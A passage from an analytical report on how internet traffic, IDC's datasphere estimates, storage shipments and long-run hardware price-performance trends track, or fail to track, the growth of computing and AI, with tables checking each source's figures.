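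The claim survived partly because it had been true for a while. In extensive correspondence and phone calls, engineers of the period told Odlyzko that traffic grew explosively in 1995 and 1996. Growth then slowed in 1997, they said, in some networks because manufacturers could not supply equipment that was fast enough. When the equipment arrived, capacity surged in 1997 and 1998, which made the claim look true again. By then most engineers at the large operators knew it was false, but some kept quiet out of loyalty to colleagues, and others found that the claim helped them win larger budgets.

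Investors and companies acted on the claim that traffic was doubling every three or four months. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, cited it as proof when he told financial analysts that the supply of fibre could not possibly meet demand within the next few years. More than a dozen companies built expensive networks because they believed traffic was growing this fast, according to a press report reposted as Neowin's *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*. Telecommunications shares crashed in 2000 when investors realised how far capacity exceeded demand. Traffic growth hadn't slowed, so even a perfectly accurate traffic series would have shown no turning point. It would have helped only by showing that growth had been about 100% a year all along.

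Managers at AT&T's internet division told customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold, so by those figures the company was rapidly losing market share. Total traffic was actually only doubling each year, so AT&T's share was doubling too. When estimating AI's share of a total, a similar error in the total's growth rate can make a rising share look like a falling one.

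### Cisco's model

From the mid-2000s the most widely quoted traffic figures came from Cisco, which makes network equipment. Cisco built its estimates mainly from people's behaviour. For each application, such as internet video, Cisco estimated the number of users and the minutes they spent on it, then multiplied by the data that a minute requires:

traffic = sum over applications of (users × minutes per user × bytes per minute).

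For example, a million people who each watched 30 hours of video a month at 2 megabits per second would generate 27 petabytes of traffic a month. If the video service switched them to a sharper picture at 4 megabits per second, traffic would double to 54 petabytes with no change in viewing time.

The user and device counts came largely from market-research firms, including IDC, and Cisco added its own estimates of adoption, minutes and bit rates. Cisco's forecasts turned out low, even though it sells the equipment that carries traffic and so had a commercial interest in high ones. Cisco (2015) expected traffic to grow 23% a year, to 2 zettabytes in 2019. That growth rate implies about 1.3 zettabytes in 2017, but Cisco (2018) estimated the 2017 total at 1.5. The forecast for 2021 also rose, from 3.3 zettabytes in Cisco (2017) to an implied 3.8 a year later.

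The 2018 edition forecast 4.8 zettabytes for 2022. Working backwards from the ITU's 2025 figures gives about 5.6 zettabytes for 2022. The two organisations don't count exactly the same traffic, and the pandemic pushed people online after the forecast was made, so a gap of about 15% is respectable for a four-year forecast. The 2018 forecast was the last in the series, and Cisco (2020) projected users, devices and connections instead.

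### Growth today

Fixed broadband networks carried 7.3 zettabytes in 2025 and mobile networks 1.5, according to ITU's *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025). Since 2021 fixed traffic has grown 16% a year and mobile traffic 19%, so the total doubles in a little over four years.

International traffic has grown somewhat faster. Average and peak traffic are rising 24% a year, according to 2026 figures from the research firm TeleGeography, reported in ServerNews' *Международная пропускная способность интернета достигла 2259 Тбит/с* (2026). International link capacity rose 23% in 2026, to 2,259 terabits per second, and has grown at the same annual rate over the past four years. Traffic and capacity are now growing at similar rates, unlike in the late 1990s.

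| Period | Traffic | Yearly growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–94 | US backbone | about 100% | Coffman and Odlyzko |
| 1994–96 | US backbone | about 860% | Coffman and Odlyzko |
| 1997–2000 | US backbones | 70–150% | Coffman and Odlyzko |
| 2017–22 | World | 26% (forecast) | Cisco |
| 2021–25 | World, fixed broadband | 16% | ITU |
| 2021–25 | World, mobile broadband | 19% | ITU |
| 2022–26 | International | 24% | ServerNews |

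The rows cover different networks, so small differences between them mean little. But the long decline in annual growth from about 100% to about 20% is far too large for differences in definitions to explain. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, while traffic grew by less than 20%.

### What traffic leaves out

Most internet traffic is video. Cisco (2017) put video's share at 73% in 2016 and expected 82% by 2021. Bytes are a poor measure of computing here because a video server mostly sends copies of stored files, which takes little computation per byte. One minute of video at 2 megabits per second is 15 megabytes, as much data as 5,000 chatbot answers of 500 words (about 3 kilobytes each), but producing those answers takes far more computation than sending the video.

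Public traffic figures also miss most of the data that computers exchange with one another. Cisco's *Global Cloud Index*, a companion series that ended in 2018, estimated that data centres handled 6.8 zettabytes in 2016. About 5.1 zettabytes stayed within a single data centre, 0.7 went from one data centre to another, and 1 went to users.

Training an AI model widens this gap. Developers usually run many copies of the model at once, each on a different part of the text. After every step, the copies exchange and average the corrections they have calculated for the model's parameters, which keeps the copies identical. In an invented but realistic case, 100 copies of a model with 100 billion parameters process 10 trillion tokens of text in a million steps. At two bytes per parameter, each set of corrections is 200 gigabytes, and a common averaging method requires each copy to send about twice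 that amount per step. The copies send about 40 exabytes in total (400 gigabytes × 100 copies × 1 million steps), which is about a million times the 40 terabytes of training text.

If the developer downloaded all of that text over the public internet, it would add about one part in 200 million to a year's broadband traffic. The 40 exabytes would equal nearly half a percent of that traffic, but they travel over cables inside the data centre. Some developers train one model across several sites, as Google did with Gemini Ultra in 2023, and the data then crosses private lines between the sites. TeleGeography finds that the private networks of large content and cloud companies are growing faster than the ordinary internet backbone and carry a rising share of international traffic. Public figures may therefore be missing more of the total each year.

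The best recent basis for estimating AI's share of traffic is a forecast by Nokia, another equipment maker. *Nokia Forecasts Global Network Traffic to Reach 3,789 EB per Month* (Baburajan, 2026) reports that Nokia expects AI-native traffic, which comes from AI applications themselves, to grow 60-fold between 2026 and 2035, to 987 exabytes a month. Total traffic grows nearly fourfold, to 3,789 exabytes a month. These figures imply about 16 exabytes of AI-native traffic a month in 2026, or about 1.7% of a total somewhat under 1,000. AI-native traffic includes some traffic between AI systems in the cloud, so AI's share of what reaches users is probably smaller still.

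AI's share of traffic depends heavily on the definition. Nokia also counts "AI-influenced" traffic, such as the extra video that people watch because a recommendation system suggested it. With that included, Nokia's growth rates imply that AI already accounts for nearly a fifth of all traffic in 2026. The narrow definition, which excludes AI-influenced traffic, is more useful for tracking AI computing, since a recommended video takes up as many bytes as one the viewer searched for.

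AI traffic is growing quickly from this small base. According to ServerNews, the network-analytics company AppLogic found that it rose 90% on fixed networks and 80% on mobile networks in 2025 but remained minor next to streaming video and social media. At a 1.7% share, 90% growth adds only about 1.5 percentage points to total traffic growth. The estimates for fixed and international traffic differ by more than that, so a forecaster would be unlikely to see an early sign of an AI boom in total traffic.

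### Forecasting electricity from traffic

Forecasts of data-centre electricity use are the best-documented case of traffic failing as a proxy for computing activity. In *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, Andrae and Edler (2015) projected this use from the growth of data traffic, with an allowance for yearly efficiency gains. In their central scenario, it would rise from about 200 terawatt-hours in 2010 to about 3,000 in 2030. In their worst case, communication technology as a whole would use 51% of the world's electricity by 2030.

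Masanet and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, counted from the bottom up instead, much as Hilbert and López did for computing capacity. They estimated the number of servers, storage drives and network devices in the world's data centres, multiplied each by its electricity use, and added the electricity used for cooling and other overheads. The yearly rates in the table are calculated from their totals.

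| Data centres worldwide | Growth factor, 2010–18 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Storage capacity | about 25 | 50% |
| Traffic | more than 10 | 33% or more |
| Computing work (workloads and compute instances) | about 6.5 | 26% |
| Electricity | 1.06 | 0.7% |

Electricity use rose from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours. If it had grown in line with traffic, it would have exceeded 1,900. Servers did more work per unit of electricity, and operators used software to run several jobs on machines that would previously have sat partly idle. Much of the work also moved from small server rooms to large data centres, which use a smaller share of their electricity for cooling. As a result, electricity use per unit of computing work fell by about 20% a year.

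Traffic was a much better guide to computing work, overstating its growth by a factor of only about 1.5 over eight years. But the agreement is looser than it looks, because Masanet and colleagues count workloads, roughly the number of jobs that servers are running, and a job in 2018 could involve many more operations than one in 2010. Their figure therefore doesn't measure growth in FLOP.

Koomey and Masanet (2021), in *Does Not Compute*, explain why multiplying traffic by an average amount of electricity per gigabyte gives wrong estimates of electricity use. Network equipment draws nearly the same power whether it is busy or almost idle, so extra traffic adds little to electricity use in the short run. Over longer periods operators add equipment, but it is much more efficient, so an average that is a few years old can be far too high. Andrae and Edler allowed for better efficiency but assumed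 it would improve much more slowly than it did, and a modest error in a yearly rate compounds into a very large one over two decades.

The flat period has since ended, largely because of AI. Shehabi and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that US data-centre electricity use rose from 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 to 176 in 2023, or about 18% a year, and that use by servers with AI chips rose from under 2 terawatt-hours in 2017 to more than 40 in 2023. Internet traffic has recently grown at close to the same rate, but this is a coincidence, because the AI servers behind much of the increase in electricity use add very little to measured traffic.

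## Market estimates of data created and stored

The most widely quoted figure for the world's data is the Global DataSphere, an estimate by the market-research firm IDC of all the data that people and machines create, capture, copy or consume in a year. *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*, by IDC's chief executive (Larini, 2026), puts it at 6.9 petabytes a second in 2025, or about 218 zettabytes for the year. That is about 25 times the traffic on the world's fixed and mobile broadband networks, partly because cameras, sensors and computers produce a lot of data that never crosses the internet.

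### How IDC makes the estimate

Reinsel, Gantz and Rydning (2018), in *The Digitization of the World*, describe the method in a one-page appendix. IDC estimates how many devices are in use in more than 70 categories, from PCs, phones and televisions to medical scanners, petrol pumps and vending machines. It then calculates how much data they create or capture, and how much copying and viewing adds. In effect,

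datasphere = sum over device types of (devices in use × data created, copied and viewed per device in a year).

Hilbert and López also multiplied device counts by a figure per device, but their figure was how much each device could store or compute. IDC uses an estimate of how much data each device produces and plays, which is harder to check.

The total is very sensitive to that estimate. For example, a hypothetical billion surveillance cameras that each record around the clock at 2 megabits per second would create 7.9 zettabytes a year, nearly as much as all broadband traffic. An analyst who assumed 4 megabits per second instead would add another 7.9 zettabytes to the total.

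IDC also counts the same content many times. Datanami's *Global DataSphere to Hit 175 Zettabytes by 2025, IDC Says* notes that IDC could count a popular picture a million times, because each copy and each viewing adds to the total. According to Larini, only a tenth of the datasphere is original content.

IDC publishes the total, its growth rate and a few breakdowns, and sells the rest. A nine-page document that defines the devices and data types costs $7,500, according to IDC's listing for the 2025 edition. A separate paid report covers the methodology and the changes from the previous forecast. So an outsider can't redo the calculation or tell which assumption changed the total from one year to the next.

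Storage makers have paid for much of the free material. EMC sponsored the early editions, Seagate sponsored the 2018 white paper by Reinsel and colleagues, and Western Digital's *The Next AI Challenge* says the company commissioned an IDC survey on AI and storage in 2026. These companies benefit if customers expect very large amounts of data. But as with Cisco's traffic forecasts, the numbers don't show an obvious upward bias, and some forecasts turned out too low.

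### Estimates and forecasts since 2012

The table lists the main editions. Several older figures come from StorageNewsletter's *Total WW Storage Data at 6.8ZB in 2020, Up 17% From 2019* (2020), and the 2021 row comes from IDC's press release *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate*. The 2025 forecast for 2029 is converted from Larini's figure of 17.1 petabytes a second.

| Edition | Starting estimate (zettabytes) | Forecast (zettabytes) | Source |
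|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.8 for 2012 | 40 for 2020 | StorageNewsletter |
| 2017 | 16.1 for 2016 | 163 for 2025 | StorageNewsletter |
| 2018 | 33 for 2018 | 175 for 2025 | Reinsel and colleagues |
| 2020 | 59 for 2020 | – | StorageNewsletter |
| 2021 | 64.2 for 2020 | about 181 for 2025 (implied by 23% a year) | IDC |
| 2025 | 218 for 2025 | 539 for 2029 | Larini |
| 2026 | 274.4 for 2026 | 718.5 for 2030 | IDC |

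The 2012 forecast for 2020 was 38% below the figure IDC later gave for that year, and the 2018 forecast for 2025 was 20% below the later figure. Nobody measured the datasphere in either year. The later figures come from the same kind of model with newer assumptions, so these gaps are not forecast errors in the usual sense.

Some of the growth in IDC's estimates may come from changes in how it makes them. Its estimates of 16.1 zettabytes for 2016 and 33 for 2018 imply growth of 43% a year, although the 2017 and 2018 editions both forecast less than 30%. Either data creation surged in those two years or IDC began to count more of it. In a 2021 press release, IDC said it had refined some of its assumptions and calculations "to better reflect reality", and it credited the high total for 2020 to people working and learning at home. The release doesn't separate the two effects.

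The wording of the definition has also changed. IDC described the 2012 total as data created and replicated, whereas IDC (2025) describes the total as data "created, captured, replicated, and consumed". The 2018 appendix already mentions calculations for consumption, so the new wording may describe what IDC was already doing. The 2025 definitions document has a section on that year's changes, but it is behind the paywall.

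A Chinese government report gives a rough cross-check. Zhang (2026) reports in *2025年我国年度数据生产量达52.26ZB* that China produced 52.26 zettabytes in 2025, or 27.44% of the world total. That implies a world total of about 190 zettabytes, 13% less than IDC's 218. The two totals have the same order of magnitude, but this is weak evidence that either is right because they may share methods or inputs.

Charts copied from site to site hide these problems. AIgazine, for example, describes a chart from the investment firm Blackstone that runs from 2 zettabytes in 2010 to 394 in 2028. A single line like this can combine estimates from different editions, interpolated values for the years between, and forecasts. The values for 2026 to 2028 were still forecasts, and any quantity that grows by a steady percentage climbs most steeply at the end of such a chart. The steep climb in those years therefore does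 not by itself show a shift to AI-driven growth, as AIgazine suggests.

### The growth rate is 27%, not 61%

Press reports on the 2018 white paper, including Datanami's, said the datasphere would grow 61% a year. The correct rate for growth from 33 to 175 zettabytes over seven years is

(175 / 33)^(1/7) − 1 = 0.269, or about 27% a year.

The white paper itself gives 27% in a chart that compares industries. Growth of 27% a year compounds to 61% over two years (1.27² = 1.61), which may explain the mistake. At 61% a year, the datasphere would have reached about 925 zettabytes in 2025, more than five times the forecast. It would have doubled in a year and a half instead of nearly three years.

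IDC's latest forecast has almost the same growth rate, 26.9% a year to 2030. The long-run growth rate changes less between editions than the estimated volume of data, but it reflects IDC's modelling as much as actual growth.

### Data created and data kept

People keep very little of the data in these totals. IDC estimated that less than 2% of the data created or copied in 2020 survived into 2021, or at most 1.3 of the 64.2 zettabytes. When someone streams a film, the television holds each part for a few seconds and then discards it. Security cameras record over old footage, and many sensors keep their readings for no more than a few milliseconds.

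Writers often confuse data created with data stored. Enterprise Storage Forum's *Worldwide Data Will Surge to 163 Zettabytes by 2025* (2017) said that in 2016 the world had stored 16 zettabytes in its devices and data centres. That was impossible, because by the count of IDC's David Reinsel and colleagues, manufacturers had shipped only 6.9 zettabytes of storage in the previous 20 years. In 2020 StorageNewsletter's editor made a similar mistake, comparing the old forecast of 40 zettabytes of created data with 6.8 zettabytes of installed storage. Reinsel wrote in to correct it, but his reply gave installed capacity in 2024 as 8.9 zettabytes, which was IDC's forecast of storage in use. IDC's forecast of installed capacity was about 13 zettabytes.

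Growth rates also differ. Between 2020 and 2026, IDC's figures for data created rose from 64.2 to 274.4 zettabytes, or about 27% a year, while installed storage rose from 6.7 to about 13 zettabytes, or about 12% a year. A forecaster who used data created as a proxy for stored data would have overstated growth over those six years by a factor of 2.2.

Neither quantity approximates the amount of text. An IDC article forecast that connected devices would create 79.4 zettabytes of data in 2025, mostly video from surveillance cameras and similar sources. The 2018 white paper had forecast more than 90 zettabytes from the same devices, about half of the total. A switch to higher-resolution cameras would enlarge the datasphere without adding any text.

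### Shipments and installed storage

Storage shipments are firmer evidence than the datasphere because manufacturers have to make, sell and account for every disk and flash drive. IDC builds its estimate of installed storage, the Global StorageSphere, from these shipments:

installed capacity = capacity shipped over the years − capacity that has failed or gone out of use.

Retirements are still an estimate. If companies keep old disks for longer than IDC assumes, the true total is higher.

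I-Connect007's *Installed Base of Storage Capacity More Than Doubling by 2023* (2019), a copy of IDC's first StorageSphere release, reports that suppliers added more than 700 exabytes of capacity in 2018, for over $88 billion. Reinsel and colleagues expected more than 22 zettabytes to ship between 2018 and 2025, with hard disks making up about 59% and flash 26%. Datanami gave this total as 42 zettabytes. These figures measure hardware capacity, so they don't depend on assumptions about how often a device records or how many people watch the result.

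Shipment data do not measure what is on the disks or how full they are. Hilbert and López could not find a figure for how full the storage in their own inventory was, but IDC estimated that about 60% of installed capacity was in use in 2019 and expected 67.5% by 2024. If that share rose as expected, stored data grew about two percentage points a year faster than capacity.

IDC's storage forecasts have been too high, whereas its datasphere forecasts have been too low. In 2021 it expected installed capacity to grow 19.2% a year, which implies about 16 zettabytes in 2025, but its current figure for 2026 is about 13 zettabytes. Readers can mistake old forecasts for records. Statista's *Total installed based of data storage capacity in the global datasphere* (2021) covers 2020 to 2025 but dates from September 2021, when 2020 was the only complete year.

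### Testing a storage extrapolation

Installed storage allows a test that the datasphere does not. In their revised figures of 2012, Hilbert and López put world storage at 309 exabytes in 2007 and its growth since 1986 at 25% a year. Someone who had extended that rate for 13 years would have forecast

309 × 1.25¹³ = 5,620 exabytes, or about 5.6 zettabytes, in 2020.

The forecast is 16% below IDC's 2020 figure of 6.7 zettabytes, but IDC counts raw capacity, while Hilbert and López counted optimally compressed bytes. They estimated that 363 exabytes of raw capacity on digital devices held 276 exabytes of compressed data in 2007. If the same ratio applied in 2020, IDC's figure would correspond to 5.1 compressed zettabytes, and the forecast would be 10% too high. Starting from the 295 exabytes that Hilbert and López first published in 2011 would give a forecast of 5.4 zettabytes, 20% below IDC's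 raw figure and 5% above its compressed equivalent. These gaps are small for a 13-year extrapolation.

Other years make it look less impressive. The 2012 figure in the next table is IDC's estimate of the world's raw installed capacity, as reported by eWeek. The 2021 figure comes from IDC's *Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026*.

| Year | Extrapolation at 25% a year (zettabytes) | IDC's installed storage (zettabytes) | Extrapolation ÷ IDC |
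|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.94 | 2.6 | 0.36 |
| 2020 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 0.84 |
| 2021 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 0.89 |
| 2026 | 21.4 | about 13 | about 1.6 |

The extrapolation was far too low in 2012, nearly right around 2020 and much too high by 2026. On IDC's figures, storage grew about 58% a year from 2007 to 2012 and only about 13% a year from 2012 to 2020, which happened to average close to 25% a year. IDC may have changed its definitions between its 2012 and 2020 estimates, which would account for part of the slowdown. But Hilbert's update also shows fast early growth, with 4.6 zettabytes in 2014 compared with 1.5 in the extrapolation.

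A more careful forecast would have used the recent growth rate for digital storage alone, about 54% a year, but it would have been less accurate. At that rate, 276 exabytes would have grown to about 76 zettabytes by 2020, 11 times IDC's figure. The long-run rate predicted the level to within an order of magnitude, but it was a poor guide to growth over any period of five or ten years.

### AI's effect on storage demand

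By 2026, AI had become one of the causes of storage growth. Seminara and Fernandez (2026), analysts at IDC, report that flash drives, hard disks and working memory were all getting more expensive each quarter, after decades of falling storage prices. They expect this pressure to last through 2027, until new factories ease it.

According to Yezhkova and Seminara (2026), also of IDC, revenue from external storage systems for companies grew 3.9% in 2025, 28.7% in the year to the first quarter of 2026 and 33.6% in the year to the second quarter, when it reached $10.3 billion. They attribute the growth to AI, the replacement of ageing equipment and customers buying early because they fear shortages. Revenue growth overstates growth in bytes because prices are rising and limited supply is holding back volumes.

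Storage revenue would have been a poor early warning of the AI boom, since it hardly grew in 2025, when the world's AI computing capacity tripled. Seminara and Fernandez say that many companies had put off replacing storage in 2024 and 2025 to spend on servers and AI. The boom therefore held storage revenue down at first and raised it later.

Shortages can also reduce other general series, such as phone shipments. Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026), in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, attribute the forecast drop to a memory shortage, which they expect to raise the average price of a phone by 27.6%, to $581. AI servers compete with phones for memory, so growth in AI can reduce the number of new phones added to an inventory that counts devices. The number of phones in use falls by much less than shipments if people keep their old ones longer.

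Surveys support a link between AI and storage but provide little evidence of its size. *AI drives enterprise storage demand as data piles up* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 94.7% of the 763 respondents to a survey commissioned by Western Digital said their organisations were storing more because of AI. The respondents were all responsible for AI infrastructure or storage, so they don't represent companies in general.

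In a separate IDC survey, 81.7% of 714 respondents whose organisations use generative AI expected it to increase their data over the next two years, and just under half of those expected growth of 25% or more. IDC forecasts that data created by organisations will grow 31.1% a year, or 72% over two years. If the respondents meant total growth, many of them expect less than IDC does, but if they meant growth from AI alone, a 25% increase would be about a third of IDC's forecast.

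IDC describes four ways generative AI adds data: datasets for training and adapting models, indexed document collections that a system searches before it answers, the output itself, and logs of every request. Much of the output is short-lived, and synthetic video can replace raw footage that a company would otherwise have kept. AI may therefore increase the datasphere more than it increases storage. IDC also expected a delay, and titled its 2024 forecast *AI Everywhere, But Upsurge in Data Will Take Time*.

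IDC now expects installed storage to double to more than 26 zettabytes by 2030, growing about 19% a year, compared with 12% a year since 2020. Monroe (2025), whose storage forecasts run to 2050, expects shipments to grow about 25% a year until 2030, partly because of generative AI. Both forecasts depend partly on assumptions about AI, so using them to predict AI's growth would partly repeat those assumptions.

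## Long-run price and performance trends in computing and storage

Records of the performance and price of computing and storage hardware go back much further than counts of the world's devices, in some cases to the nineteenth century. Some series track the best machine available at each date, and others track price-performance, which is how much computing or storage one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Neither kind depends on how many machines people own. If this year's disk holds twice as much as last year's at the same price, price-performance doubles immediately, but the world's storage capacity grows only as people buy the new disks.

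### Performance by function

Koh and Magee (2006) measured progress by what a technology does, which allows comparisons between machines as different as a mechanical calculator and a microchip. They tracked three functions, each with one measure of performance and one of value for money. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) describes the measures and reanalyses the data.

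| Function | Performance | Value for money | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing information | Capacity per unit of volume | Capacity per dollar | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical discs |
| Moving information | Kilobits per second | Kilobits per second, divided by kilometres and dollars | Single, coaxial and optical cables |
| Transforming information | MIPS | MIPS per dollar | Mechanical calculators and computers built from vacuum tubes, transistors or integrated circuits |

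A record series includes only devices that beat every earlier one, so researchers can leave out ordinary machines without distorting the trend. This helps when historical data are patchy. But the series gives little information about the machines most people own.

### The price of a computation

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gathered prices and speeds for 253 devices, including the abacus, adding machines, mainframes and PCs. His unit of speed is a person calculating by hand, who needs about 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. The cost of a computation is roughly

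cost per computation = (yearly cost of owning and running the machine) ÷ (hours of use × computations per hour).

Nordhaus sets the yearly cost of ownership at 20% of the machine's price, half for interest and half for depreciation, and assumes 2,000 hours of use a year. A $1,000 computer therefore costs 10 cents an hour before running costs. An AI data centre that runs day and night would spread the same cost over about four times as many hours. That would make each computation cheaper but wouldn't change the growth rate.

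Adjusted for inflation, the price of computing power fell by a factor of about seven trillion from hand calculation to the computers of 2006. Almost all of the fall came after a break in the trend around 1944. Before then, the price fell by less than 1% a year. Nordhaus warns of large errors in the early data, where estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) applies a similar approach to chips up to 2022. It uses the SPEC tests, a standard set of programs, for central processors (CPUs) and Epoch AI's data for graphics processors (GPUs). The table converts the published rates into ordinary yearly growth.

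| Hardware | Period | Yearly growth in price-performance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 1945–55 | 57% | Nordhaus |
| Computers | 1975–85 | 24% | Nordhaus |
| Computers | 1985–95 | 110% | Nordhaus |
| Computers | 1995–2006 | 84% | Nordhaus |
| CPUs | 2000–05 | 57% | Coyle and Hampton |
| CPUs | 2005–15 | 23% | Coyle and Hampton |
| CPUs | 2015–22 | 3% | Coyle and Hampton |
| GPUs | 2006–15 | 39% | Coyle and Hampton |
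| GPUs | 2015–22 | 21% | Coyle and Hampton |
| AI chips | since 2023 | 49% | Epoch AI |

The conversion matters because both studies publish logarithmic rates, but Nordhaus uses natural logarithms and Coyle and Hampton use base 10. Coyle and Hampton describe the cost of GPU computation after 2015 as falling by about 8% a year. This is a base-10 rate of 0.081, so price-performance grows about 21% a year (10^0.081 ≈ 1.21), or 6.5-fold in ten years. Read as an ordinary percentage, 8% would imply that price-performance only roughly doubles in that time.

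The 3% for recent CPUs is an average of four tests with differing results. Price-performance grew 10% to 12% a year after 2015 on the tests of how many tasks a machine finishes in a given time. But the cost of computation rose about 15% a year on the test of how fast a machine completes a single task involving decimal numbers. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing may have pushed up the prices of machines that do such work well.

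Estimated price-performance growth for all chips together depends heavily on the GPU share. The study had no figures on how much of the world's computing runs on GPUs, so it used several assumptions. Price-performance grew about 4% a year after 2015 if the GPU share rose from 1% in 2006 to 5% in 2022, and 21% a year if the share rose to 50%.

Nordhaus also compared two popular benchmarks of the same 30 PCs, covering 11 months in 1998 and 1999. They gave yearly growth in price-performance of 27% and 46%, and their publishers couldn't explain the difference. Over the long run the errors seem to cancel out. When his colleague Ray Fair timed a modern PC on simple additions and multiplications, it was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion in Nordhaus's index. As with the world inventories, the long-run rate is more trustworthy than the rate for any short period.

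Nordhaus's conversion factors also allow a rough comparison of MIPS with FLOP/s. He rates one instruction per second at about 150 times the speed of calculation by hand and one FLOP/s at about 475 times, so one FLOP is worth about three instructions, whereas Grace treated them as equal.

A price series can also imply very different growth from an inventory of capacity. Nordhaus's rates imply that price-performance rose about 640,000-fold between 1986 and 2006, while Hilbert and López's inventory implies that the world's general-purpose computing capacity rose about 14,000-fold. Taken literally, the two figures would mean spending on computers fell by 98%. More likely, Nordhaus's sample shifted towards cheaper machines. Between the 1980s and 2000–06, the median machine's speed rose about 5,600-fold, but the median cost of computing power fell about 350,000-fold. Replacing an expensive machine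 with a cheap PC of the same speed improves price-performance without adding capacity.

### Whether the growth is exponential

The futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace". Strictly, exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Koh and Magee fitted such lines to their six series and judged them all roughly exponential.

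Nagy and colleagues tested that judgement on the same six series, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century. They fitted a curve that can bend either way:

log y(t) = (1/λ) × log(1 + λ(α + βt)) + error,

where y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the starting level and the initial speed of growth. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes the straight line α + βt, so growth is exponential. If λ is negative, growth is faster than exponential and the doubling time shrinks steadily, by about 0.69 × |λ| years each year. With λ at −0.05, for example, a doubling time of three years would reach zero in about 87 years.

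Koh and Magee's method also assumed that the errors in different observations were independent. They weren't, so Nagy and colleagues allowed errors close together in time to be correlated. Even then, λ was negative in all six series and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero, so they rejected the plain exponential for each one.

Nagy and colleagues could not establish which curve should replace the single exponential. The accelerating curve must fail at some point, because its doubling time eventually reaches zero, which would require impossible, infinite performance. They also tried two exponentials joined at a break, and Kurzweil's proposal that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The joined exponentials did best in five of the six series on a score that penalises extra parameters, but the differences were too small to show which curve is right. All the curves fit the past closely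 but diverge widely when extrapolated, and they warn that a good fit to past data is unreliable evidence about the future.

Later data support the warning. CPU price-performance growth slowed after 2005 and again after 2015, so a forecaster who expected doubling times to keep shrinking would have been wrong. Until around 2004, engineers could shrink transistors without increasing the power used per unit of chip area. After that, faster clocks would have produced too much heat, so manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead. This helps programs that can split their work into parallel parts, including most AI programs, but does little for the rest.

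Tuomi (2002), in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, criticised claims of exponential growth. Moore's Law began as Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component doubled every year. Moore later changed the period to two years, and others turned the law into a claim that computing power doubles every 18 months. Tuomi counted the transistors on Intel's processors and found a doubling time of about 22 months in the 1970s, 33 months in the period after the 80386 processor and 54 months across the first Pentium families. If the count had doubled every 18 months from 1971, a chip in 2000 would have had more than 1.4 billion transistors, whereas the Pentium 4 had 42 million.

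The transistor count could also jump for reasons unrelated to faster calculation. In 1998 Intel released two versions of its Celeron processor a couple of months apart, one with 7.5 million transistors and the other with 19 million. The extra transistors were memory that Intel had moved onto the chip.

Tuomi's argument about prices is weaker because of an arithmetical mistake. He cites estimates that desktop computer prices, adjusted for quality, fell 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year from 1989 to 1994 and 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. He converts these into halving times of about 50, 28 and 24 months, but those are the doubling times for something growing at those rates. A price that falls 41% a year is at 59% of its starting level after one year and 35% after two. The correct halving times are 42, 20 and 16 months, so by this estimate prices in the late 1990s were halving faster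 than the 18 months of the popular rule. Tuomi is still right that the rate was far from constant. He also cites an estimate by the economist Ariel Pakes that PC prices fell only 17% a year from 1995 to 2000.

Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were correct, the quarter-MIPS machine costing several million dollars that he had used at MIT in 1967, and the 1,000-MIPS computer he had recently bought for $2,000, "never really existed". The comparison implies that price-performance grew by at least 50% a year on average. But two machines can only give an average, and Tuomi had denied that growth was regular, not that progress was enormous. Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, conclude that the two men used "exponential" differently, Tuomi strictly and Kurzweil very loosely.

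The loose sense isn't good enough for most forecasts. In Nordhaus's data, price-performance grew 24% a year from 1975 to 1985. Extending that rate for another ten years would have predicted a ninefold improvement, but the actual improvement was about 1,700-fold.

### Memory and disks

Muehlhauser and Rieber checked several technologies separately. They extended Koh and Magee's data with prices and speeds from computer review sites, and found that MIPS per dollar was still growing exponentially. This contradicts the slowdown that Coyle and Hampton found from 2005, probably in part because the SPEC programs measure performance differently from MIPS.

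Progress in memory had clearly slowed. The capacity of a DRAM chip, the usual type of working memory, quadrupled every three years (59% a year) for two decades. From 1998 it doubled every two years (41% a year), and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once (19% a year). Growth in capacity per dollar slowed too, and an index that Tuomi cites suggests this slowdown began much earlier. Memory-chip prices in that index fell 41% a year in the late 1970s but only about 19% a year from 1986 to 1996.

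Hard disk prices had fallen roughly exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories in October 2011. Prices then rose for a while and stayed comparatively flat up to the time of Muehlhauser and Rieber's article, a change that no one could have predicted from the earlier price series. Companies that had set their own prices assuming disks would keep getting cheaper, such as the online backup firm Backblaze, struggled to maintain those prices.

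Demand, including demand from AI, is a large part of the reason for the 2026 price increases that IDC reported. A forecaster who took falling storage prices as a sign of healthy growth in computing would have wrongly read these increases as a sign of weak growth.

### Arithmetic has outpaced memory

The parts of a computer have improved at very different rates. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami et al., 2024) compares three measures over 20 years. The yearly rates are calculated from the paper's totals.

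| Measure | Growth factor over 20 years | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed of chips | 60,000 | 73% |
| Memory bandwidth (speed of reading from DRAM) | 100 | 26% |
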